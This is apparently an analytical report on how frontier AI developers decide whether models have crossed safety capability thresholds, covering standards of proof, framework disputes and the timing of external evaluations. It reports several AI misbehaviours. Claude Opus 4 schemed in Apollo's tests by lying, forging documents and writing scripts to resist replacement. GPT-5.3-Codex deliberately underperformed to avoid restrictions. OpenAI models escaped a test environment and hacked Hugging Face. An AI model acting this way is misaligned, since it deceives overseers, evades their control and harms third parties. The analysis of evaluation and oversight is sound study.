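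Anthropic's earlier policy came closest to this. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". If staff could not show that, the company had to act as though the model had crossed one. This standard required ruling out a crossing with a margin of safety, though "sufficiently far" is still a matter of judgement.

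Version 3 is less clear. Anthropic moved its thresholds into recommendations for the whole industry, where they describe abilities that "would call for heightened mitigations". That wording does not specify how sure anyone must be that a model has the ability. The definitions have also been unsettled, since Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in version 3.1, about five weeks after version 3.0 took effect.

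OpenAI has never set a clear standard of proof. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tied release to a risk score. Karnofsky quotes the rule that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". The rule did not specify how confident the company had to be in the score.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach, bases the decision on a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group "may conclude" that it has not crossed the capability threshold. The framework does not specify what the group should conclude if the scores are higher and further research does not settle the matter. It leans towards caution in places. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards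 when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it requires extra protection during development for models it forecasts will reach the Critical level.

Google DeepMind's first framework relied on early-warning tests, which were supposed to trigger before a model gained a dangerous ability. According to Karnofsky, the company wrote that a model "may reach evaluation thresholds before mitigations at appropriate levels are ready". It would then pause deployment or development, or introduce measures such as more precise tests. This approach is close to a rule-out standard, but the option of more precise tests would have let the company continue while it looked for better evidence. Google DeepMind kept the early-warning approach in later versions.

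Amazon, by contrast, applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so its standard requires evidence of a crossing. Under the current wording of most other policies, a developer can choose its standard after seeing the results.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every previous model. One piece of evidence was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 did about two and a half times as well as those who had only the internet.

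The American and British government institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, but Anthropic explained its decision mainly through tests it had run or commissioned. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not need the stronger safeguards, so a model could still meet the rule-out standard when the evidence was good enough.

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice the help the threshold describes. SecureBio tested the agent's biological abilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute attacked its safeguards. OpenAI presented the decision as a precaution, so neither organisation had to prove the agent was dangerous.

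OpenAI has continued to treat frontier models as High in biology as a precaution, including GPT-6 Astra, fourteen months after ChatGPT agent. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and it scored above the indicative threshold on three, though OpenAI thinks two of these may have become too easy to be informative. On a test of practical know-how, Astra's raw score was 63%, below the 80% threshold. But the model had refused many questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct so that safety training does not hide a model's ability. Counting them this way raised the score to 90%. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion.

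### GPT-5.3-Codex and the canary tests

OpenAI used the same approach for cybersecurity in February 2026. It wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that this coding model had reached the High threshold, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out.

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills. The attackers had to discover advanced vulnerabilities, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to cause large-scale damage or avoid detection. OpenAI assigned a test to each skill and set a "canary threshold" for each test. A model that fell below any of them would lack a necessary skill, so OpenAI could rule out the High level. A model that passed all three might be High, but the tests could not prove it, partly because their simulated networks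 had no defenders who might notice the attack.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It did about as well as its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles, and it scored 90%, up from 87%, on CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model can exploit flaws in web applications. OpenAI had earlier judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be classified as High. If that was because of its CVE-Bench score, a gain of three percentage points helped to change the classification.

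Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tested a nearly final version of GPT-5.3-Codex and found a less consistent improvement. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but did slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios, which require planning and carrying out an attack in several stages. These results would have been a strong argument against classifying the model as High if the standard had required evidence that it crossed the threshold. Because the standard was whether OpenAI could rule out a crossing, the company could acknowledge the results and still apply the safeguards. Critics later disputed whether it had applied all the safeguards required at that level.

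Apollo gave OpenAI another reason for caution when it reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology and chemistry questions, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Such underperformance makes a test less likely to catch a real crossing, which would lower the 70% in the invented example. If testers cannot overcome the problem, OpenAI's framework recommends using a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability.

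OpenAI was more confident about AI research, where it said it could "rule out" that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High capability threshold. To reach that threshold, a model has to be as useful as a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI relied on two tests, in which the model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly worse. In one, models had to diagnose 20 problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects. OpenAI later found that some of these problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so failing them was not evidence that a model was below the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex might still have been well below it.

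### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to a finding

OpenAI was at first unsure whether Astra had crossed a risk threshold, and later reached a finding. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI based its doubt on expert opinion and several days of internal tests.

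The doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and to begin monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of the amount used by the work it monitored, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost followed from the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have incurred it even if Astra had been less capable.

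By 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI had positive evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of these vulnerabilities in training, and in one case Astra had recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

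OpenAI's experts then asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra broke into a test version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this version lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

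Irregular's findings were again more moderate. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in a database system, a browser and a phone. But Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections for the test and saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

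The two accounts may not conflict, because OpenAI and Irregular tested different targets and may define "hardened" differently. Still, the Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. A strict reader could have asked for more evidence, but OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion. Irregular's report could have changed the determination only if OpenAI had agreed with it.

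### Where OpenAI found that Astra was below the line

For biology, OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical". The company used four tests of biological design, and the model scored below the indicative threshold on all of them. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 at predicting which variants of a harmless virus would assemble properly, and 0.40 against 0.60 at predicting how mutations would change a human protein. A version trained without refusals scored 0.45 against 0.75 at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals. The model was also clearly below the threshold on the fourth test, which involved the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria.

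A developer could use results like these to rule out a crossing if every dangerous model would pass the tests. OpenAI argues that predicting mutations is a more limited task than designing something new, so a low score "may indicate" that the model is not Critical. The canary tests rely on this reasoning, but it deserves less weight here for two reasons. OpenAI describes the indicative thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also cover only part of the Critical threshold, because another part, completing the whole engineering cycle of a known pathogen, does not require designing anything new.

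SecureBio's results were somewhat more worrying. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests, although it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or worse on two others. SecureBio also tested how well models could evade the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. A version of Astra without refusals gave the first answer to receive full marks on both criteria, but SecureBio's experts doubted that it would work efficiently and reliably. These findings do not prove that Astra had reached the Critical level. Under a strict rule-out standard, however, OpenAI would have needed to explain why the findings left no serious doubt that Astra was below that level, and it published only a summary of them beside its own conclusion.

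OpenAI also concluded that Astra was below the High level in AI research. Astra found and fixed the cause of about 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. OpenAI reported that this result was below its indicative threshold.

### Anthropic's higher thresholds

Anthropic's higher biological threshold covers models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. In May 2025, the company ruled out that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but could not rule out that it had crossed the lower one. When it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it still judged the model to be below the higher threshold, but acknowledged that the case for this was less clear than it would have liked. No outside reviewer published a comparable assessment of that judgement. METR's three reviews covered sabotage and automated research, not biology.

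To rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied on the employee survey that METR criticised. The survey's lowest answer covered any chance below 50%, but a threshold whose safeguards become worthwhile at 2%, as in the invented example, needs a much more precise answer. Anthropic said it had ruled out a crossing, but on this question it came close to requiring evidence that a crossing was more likely than not.

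Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a model that crossed the automated-research threshold would need a written argument that its risks from misalignment were acceptable. After Opus 4.5, the company decided as a precaution to write sabotage risk reports to this standard for all clearly more capable frontier models, to avoid difficult judgements about an unclear threshold. METR could therefore review the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 even though Anthropic had not declared that the model crossed the threshold. Writing a report is much less burdensome than delaying a model or defending its weights against a foreign government.

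### What each standard encourages

The rule-out standard gives a developer a reason to improve its tests. If a test catches few dangerous models, a negative result does not justify dropping the safeguards, so the developer has to build a better test or keep paying for the safeguards. Under the evidence-of-crossing standard, a weak test benefits the developer. In the invented example, a test that caught 35% of crossed models instead of 70% would flag only 7 of the 20, and the other 13 could go on sale without safeguards. This could happen without any cheating if a company chose a small testing budget, stopped testing when the model refused, or postponed an expensive laboratory study.

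The rule-out standard also has a drawback, because safeguards stop legitimate work too. Defenders demonstrate that vulnerabilities are exploitable to decide which flaws to fix first. When OpenAI gave Astra tasks of this kind with its ordinary safeguards on, the model completed only 2.4% of them. For defenders in OpenAI's trusted access programme, the figure was 92%. If Astra lacked the dangerous ability, everyone outside the programme would lose this help needlessly.

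Another drawback is that nobody finds out whether the model has crossed the threshold, because a developer that has already applied the safeguards as a precaution has less reason to fund a study that would settle the question. Anthropic gave a related difficulty as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It had hoped that thresholds would be clear signals for the whole industry to act, but its models had entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", as *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* describes. The models passed its quick biology tests too easily for the tests to show that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. A company can act on that kind of doubt by itself, but it will struggle to persuade competitors or legislators to do the same.

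Outsiders can learn much more from a positive finding than they would from a threshold applied to every model "as a precaution". When OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, it could describe the browser attack and the previously unknown flaws, and other companies and governments could draw conclusions about their own systems.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by using the standards in turn, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities. It can apply safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out a crossing, then keep looking for proof and publish what it finds. This worked within a month for cybersecurity because experts could ask the model to break into real software. In biology, the equivalent experiment needs novices, laboratories and a harmless substitute for the weapon, and the company may be selling a newer model by the time it is finished.

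### Whether cost decides the standard

There is some evidence that developers are strict when safeguards are easy to apply and lenient when they are burdensome. OpenAI outlined plans for stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, a month before it treated ChatGPT agent as High. Once those safeguards existed, applying them to each new model took relatively little work. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate protections. For biology, OpenAI accepted four low scores on preliminary tests as enough to avoid this requirement. Anthropic likewise wrote sabotage reports, which take little work, without waiting for proof. But it accepted an unclear case for being below the higher biological threshold, which would have required much more demanding protection.

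Saving money alone does not explain two of OpenAI's decisions about which standard to apply. In August it applied the rule-out standard to Astra's hacking abilities, even though this meant pausing some work on its most valuable model. It also found that Astra was below the High level in AI research, when it could have declared Astra High as a precaution at little extra cost, because that level mainly requires security controls that the High level in biology already demanded. OpenAI may have had other reasons not to do so, since announcing that its models were starting to accelerate AI research would have attracted attention from regulators and the public.

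The evidence also differed between cases. Astra's hacking scores were extremely high, but on two of the design tests it reached at most two-thirds of the indicative threshold. A developer applying the same standard to both would probably also have reached different conclusions, so the pattern is consistent with cost influencing the choice but doesn't prove it. The best evidence for that influence is the weaker cases for Anthropic's higher thresholds, where the company recognised how little certainty it had, or reviewers showed it.

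If a developer stated in advance how low the chance that a model had crossed the threshold must be before it would drop the safeguards, outsiders could check whether it kept to that figure when the safeguards became expensive. An evaluator could argue that a result left the chance at 8% when the company had set the limit at 2%. Under OpenAI's "holistic judgment", an evaluator can only argue that it would have judged differently.

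## Disputes over whether a threshold was crossed and what it required

Even when a developer states its standard of proof precisely, others can dispute what its framework covers or which safeguards a threshold triggers. Outsiders had such disputes with Anthropic over a model it released in 2025 and with OpenAI over two episodes in 2026. Each time, the company interpreted its own framework.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

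Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the same month that its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect. The policy set capability thresholds in only two areas, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. No threshold covered a model's willingness to deceive people. The policy mentioned that a model might undermine its operators' goals only as an example of a future risk that could lead Anthropic to refine the policy.

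Deception could still matter indirectly, because a model able to replace an entry-level researcher needed a written argument that its risks from misalignment were acceptable. Anthropic would rule out that ability if the model could not complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks. Staff were to include outside findings in the final assessment "when available", and the Responsible Scaling Officer made judgement calls about what the policy meant.

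Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. In these tests, Apollo gives a model a goal inside an invented company and lets it discover a threat to that goal, such as a plan to replace the model with another one. The testers watch whether the model lies or tampers with files to protect the goal. In the harshest setting, they tell the model that nothing else matters. In a milder one, they state the goal without emphasis, and in one task they give the model no goal at all.

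The early version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept lying when testers asked follow-up questions. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes one run in which the model tried to preserve a company's commitment to animal welfare. It drew up a "legally binding" document with invented signatures and $5 billion in penalties, and wrote scripts to restore its preferred settings if anyone changed them. The scripts contained mistakes and would probably have failed even inside the simulation.

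Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. But because the model schemed so often, Apollo wrote that it would "advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Anthropic published this advice in the system card for Opus 4.

Some outside readers thought the release was acceptable but the testing incomplete. In a discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum user found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version, but thought it far worse that other companies admitted no such risks. In *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a commentator worried that the early version's obvious faults had hidden subtler ones, but agreed that releasing the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

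Anthropic accepted Apollo's findings and reported that it had seen much the same behaviour itself. It attributed most of this behaviour to the early version's readiness to obey harmful system prompts (system prompts are standing instructions given to a model at the start of a conversation). Staff had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained such harmful prompts. Restoring it and making several other changes largely solved the problem. Anthropic also objected that most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that details such as a company called SocialMedia Co. made them artificial.

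Anthropic acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. Based on its own tests in similar scenarios, it believed the model now behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". It then released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse, which were unrelated to Apollo's advice.

Apollo tested the released version only afterwards. When testers stated the goal without emphasis, or gave no goal, the model schemed about half as often as the early version, though still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When they told it that nothing else mattered, its overall rate of scheming had not changed significantly, because it schemed less on four tasks but more on three. Anthropic was therefore right that further training had helped, but Opus 4 still stood out among the company's own models. It may have stood out less among other companies' models,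 since Apollo had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it gave its advice.

Apollo Research also came to doubt its own advice. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or which safeguards would surround it, and it found real behaviour hard to predict from such simple scenarios. It described the advice as a "soft recommendation" not to deploy that version before further investigation and training, and published a clearer wording. Anthropic could claim to have followed the reworded advice, because it had looked for the cause and trained the model further. But it had not repeated Apollo's tests before release to check how well the training had worked, and its policy did not require it to.

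### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

OpenAI's first dispute began after it had already applied a threshold. Its Preparedness Framework calls for misalignment safeguards when a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity. These are meant to stop the model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, because a model that is skilled at hacking is harder to contain if it acts against its developer's wishes. They are separate from the safeguards that stop customers from using a model to hack.

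In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. The group argued this broke California's new SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law.

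OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card released with the model. According to the card, a model needs the extra safeguards only when its High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

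OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy. A model that can exploit a flaw but loses track of its plan after an hour has little chance of running a long campaign against its developer, and safeguards against such a campaign cost money. But the framework's readers had to learn about this condition from a document OpenAI published with the product. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he had read the relevant documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

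The two sides also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure this, so it uses tests it believes can stand in for it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, especially as a previous, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability High because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it considered it enough that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. If OpenAI had applied the same standard to autonomy as to hacking, its doubts about its own tests would have been a reason to add the safeguards.

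The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. GPT-5.3-Codex stayed on sale. The state sued OpenAI in November, but over the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The models that broke into Hugging Face

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, which OpenAI later applied to Astra, if it can either break into many well-protected systems unaided or devise new kinds of attack from only a general goal. Either capability requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate protections.

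On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions. The models were apparently seeking information about the test they were taking, and no human had directed them to attack anyone. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been widely available since 9 July (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). A Critical rating would therefore have applied to a model that OpenAI was already selling.

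There is a serious argument that the models met the Critical definition. They planned a multistep attack on a real company while pursuing only a goal set by a test, and they found a previously unreported flaw. An evaluator could hardly design a more realistic exercise. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, stressed that there was "no human in the loop" and that the attack had caused real harm.

There is also a good argument that the models did not reach the Critical threshold. The first route to Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the models broke into one company. Stolen credentials are an old method, so a strict reader could doubt that this was a new kind of attack. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face's servers were as well protected as the definition requires. Outsiders could not settle these points from OpenAI's first account. Three days after the disclosure,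 *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for OpenAI to reveal more.

Other critics blamed OpenAI's precautions more than the models' abilities. Jake Williams, a researcher at the security firm IANS Research, strongly suspected a "control failure" in OpenAI's testing laboratory and did not believe its claim that the environment was highly isolated. On this view, even a model well below the Critical threshold could have escaped from a badly built environment, so the attack would be better evidence of poor isolation than of a crossed threshold.

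OpenAI's own description of the attack supported the same view. It called the attack a "warning shot" and said that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. It promised more isolated test environments and better controls on its agents. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. Astra was not the model that broke into Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, so OpenAI apparently did not think the model responsible had reached that threshold.

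No outside party could force OpenAI to explain why the July models fell short of Critical. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington pushing for a quick rollout of the model that had just hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some frontier training in August but set the length and scope of the pause itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's suit accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

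OpenAI was stricter with its next model, Astra. On 7 August, 17 days after disclosing the attack, it restricted internal work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. By the same standard, it would have had to show that there was no serious doubt the July models were below Critical, which would have been difficult after their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have had test results that put those models well below Astra, and Astra later scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. But scoring lower than Astra does not prove that a model is below the threshold.

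### The developer can rewrite the text

A developer that dislikes what its framework requires can also amend it. Anthropic made the most important change of this kind in February 2026. According to GovAI's summary, its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. Version 2.2 still contained a firm promise to pause training if a model was as capable as one that required stronger security, and to resume only once that security was in place. As a last resort, Anthropic would withdraw a deployed model or delete its weights.

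Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced these promises with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own precautions are worse than theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will try to match it but might not delay anything. Version 3.4 kept the appendix on competitors.

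Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while the others continued without strong safeguards, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

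The argument is strong for a single company in a race it cannot stop, but every company in the race can use it, and if each waits for proof that its rivals are being careful, nobody pauses. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead and whether its rivals' safety arguments are good, often with little information about them. In 2025, an evaluator who persuaded Anthropic that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered an obligation. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could be persuaded and still go ahead because a competitor was close behind.

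Version 3.0 does make that decision harder in one way. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and then inform the board and the Trust.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a supporter of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions expressly warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the old pledge protected the public less than many people thought.

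Anthropic had also changed its thresholds earlier. In October 2024 it downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching that level had automatically required stronger safeguards, but now it would prompt more tests and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic had come to believe that the ability, at the level it first described, did not justify the safeguards. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and asked staff for a broader argument that a model was far from each threshold, because it thought fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. This may be a better way to judge a model, but it is harder for outsiders to check, because a broad argument leaves much more room for interpretation than comparing a score with a published limit.

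OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk. The company reasons that such a release raises the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards can prevent less of it. To do this, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor.

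The public announcement is a useful condition because critics would know that OpenAI had changed its requirements and could question its reasons. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the other conditions. Even if an evaluator proved that a model had crossed a threshold and OpenAI agreed, OpenAI could still apply weaker safeguards than its framework first called for.

Meta defined its thresholds partly by comparison with other sources of help. Under the framework it published in February 2025, a model reached a threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) objects that this could exclude a dangerous model because another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Meta also required the model to have all the abilities needed for the scenario, so a model that helped with a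 single important step might not count.

Such a comparison makes sense because withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI measures its biological threshold in a similar way but fixes the comparison at the tools available in 2021. Meta did not make clear what it was comparing against. In the example of the model that solved fourteen of twenty laboratory problems, suppose a rival's public model solves thirteen. The evaluator could be right that the new model helps novices, and Meta could still conclude that it does not do so uniquely. Two careless developers could each cite the other's model to excuse their own.

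### What a neutral interpreter would have changed

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on Opus 4. Version 2.2 of the policy had no threshold for deception, so a neutral interpreter applying it could not have blocked the model for being deceptive. But the interpreter could have ruled that an assessment of the final model was incomplete without results from the tests that had prompted Apollo's warning, and Anthropic would then have had to let Apollo repeat them before release. Since Apollo thought that even the early version could not cause a catastrophe, this would probably have led to a short delay and a more accurate system card.

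Anthropic ruled that Opus 4 was below its threshold for automated research, so it did not have to argue that misaligned goals posed an acceptable risk. An interpreter could also have checked that ruling. METR saw the internal evidence for it later in 2025, months after the release, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, so an earlier check would probably have confirmed the decision.

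OpenAI made the final decision on GPT-5.3-Codex, a case in which a neutral interpreter could have changed more. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it more clearly. The same reasoning applies to a safety framework, though it is not a contract. An interpreter who followed this rule would have required OpenAI to add the misalignment safeguards or hold the model back. One who accepted OpenAI's reading would still have had to decide whether a few stand-in tests were good enough evidence about autonomy.

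OpenAI could have avoided a ruling against it by amending its framework first. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it, and not lie about it, and that the company may change the plan as needed. An interpreter would therefore have had lasting power only if amendments did not apply to models already in testing. Without such a rule, the gain would have been modest, since OpenAI would only have had to weaken its promise openly before the launch instead of explaining it afterwards.

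OpenAI also decided alone that the models behind the July attack were not Critical. A neutral interpreter who read the definition strictly might have agreed, since the models had attacked a single company, partly with stolen passwords or keys. An interpreter who applied the rule-out standard, as OpenAI did to Astra in August, would probably have required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate protections, which could have stopped work on its leading models for weeks. The interpreter would have needed the records of the attack and OpenAI's own test results to choose between those readings, and only OpenAI had both in July.

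## Whether external tests come early enough to affect a release

Timing can keep an external finding from affecting a release, even when a neutral interpreter has every record and nobody disputes the finding. The finding may reach the developer after customers have the model, or it may describe a version that the developer has since retrained. An evaluator with only a few days may also learn too little to justify a delay.

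### A release schedule

The dates in this table are invented because developers rarely publish their launch schedules. They are for the model that solved fourteen of twenty laboratory problems, which its developer plans to release on 1 March.

| Date | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December | Finishes the main training run and starts shaping the model's behaviour | No access |
| 12 January | Lets its own engineers use an early version for coding | No access |
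| 26 January | Promises customers a launch on 1 March | Negotiates access |
| 12 February | Hands over a near-final version and continues safety training | Starts testing |
| 19 February | Receives the findings | Loses access and sends a summary |
| 24 February | Chooses the final version and completes the system card | Checks how the card describes its work |
| 1 March | Releases the model | |
| 26 March | | Publishes its full report |

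The developer learns about the fourteen problems ten days before the launch. In that time it could tighten a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, but it could hardly retrain the model and have the evaluator test it again. It chose the launch date more than three weeks before it heard the result, so a delay would mean breaking a promise to customers. If it had heard the result on 12 January, it would only have had to change an internal plan. The public reads the evaluator's report 25 days after the model goes on sale.

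### How much time evaluators get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published evaluation reports and found that some evaluators got no access before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 working days. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

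With three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing question sets and basic prompts, which reveal obvious weaknesses. They usually lack time to design new tests, build software tools around the model, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Charnock and colleagues expect short tests to miss dangerous abilities, and sometimes to overstate them because evaluators lack time to check surprising results. They assume the number of testers stays the same. A developer could make up for some of the lost time by admitting a larger team.

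Short access makes rare behaviour especially hard to find. Suppose a model attacks a forbidden target in 0.4% of runs. An evaluator with time for 100 runs has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no attack. With 1,000 runs, the chance of missing it falls below 2%. Evaluators can run many copies at once, but only if the developer's usage limits allow it and the evaluators have time to read the results.

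The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected access periods for models released in 2025, largely from the companies' own survey answers. The table adds Sonnet 4.5's access period from Charnock and colleagues and GPT-6 Astra's from OpenAI's system card.

| Model | Longest reported outside access before release | Version tested | Outside tests and internal use |
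|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Pre-release version | Not stated |
| GPT-5 | Between two and three weeks | Early versions and final candidates | Tests finished after broad internal use began |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Between three and five weeks | A preview version, with safety filters off | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Included a version without refusal training | Tests finished before broad internal use |
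| GPT-6 Astra | Three days for Apollo; no figure for the others | Near-final version for Apollo | OpenAI ran its own required tests before internal use |

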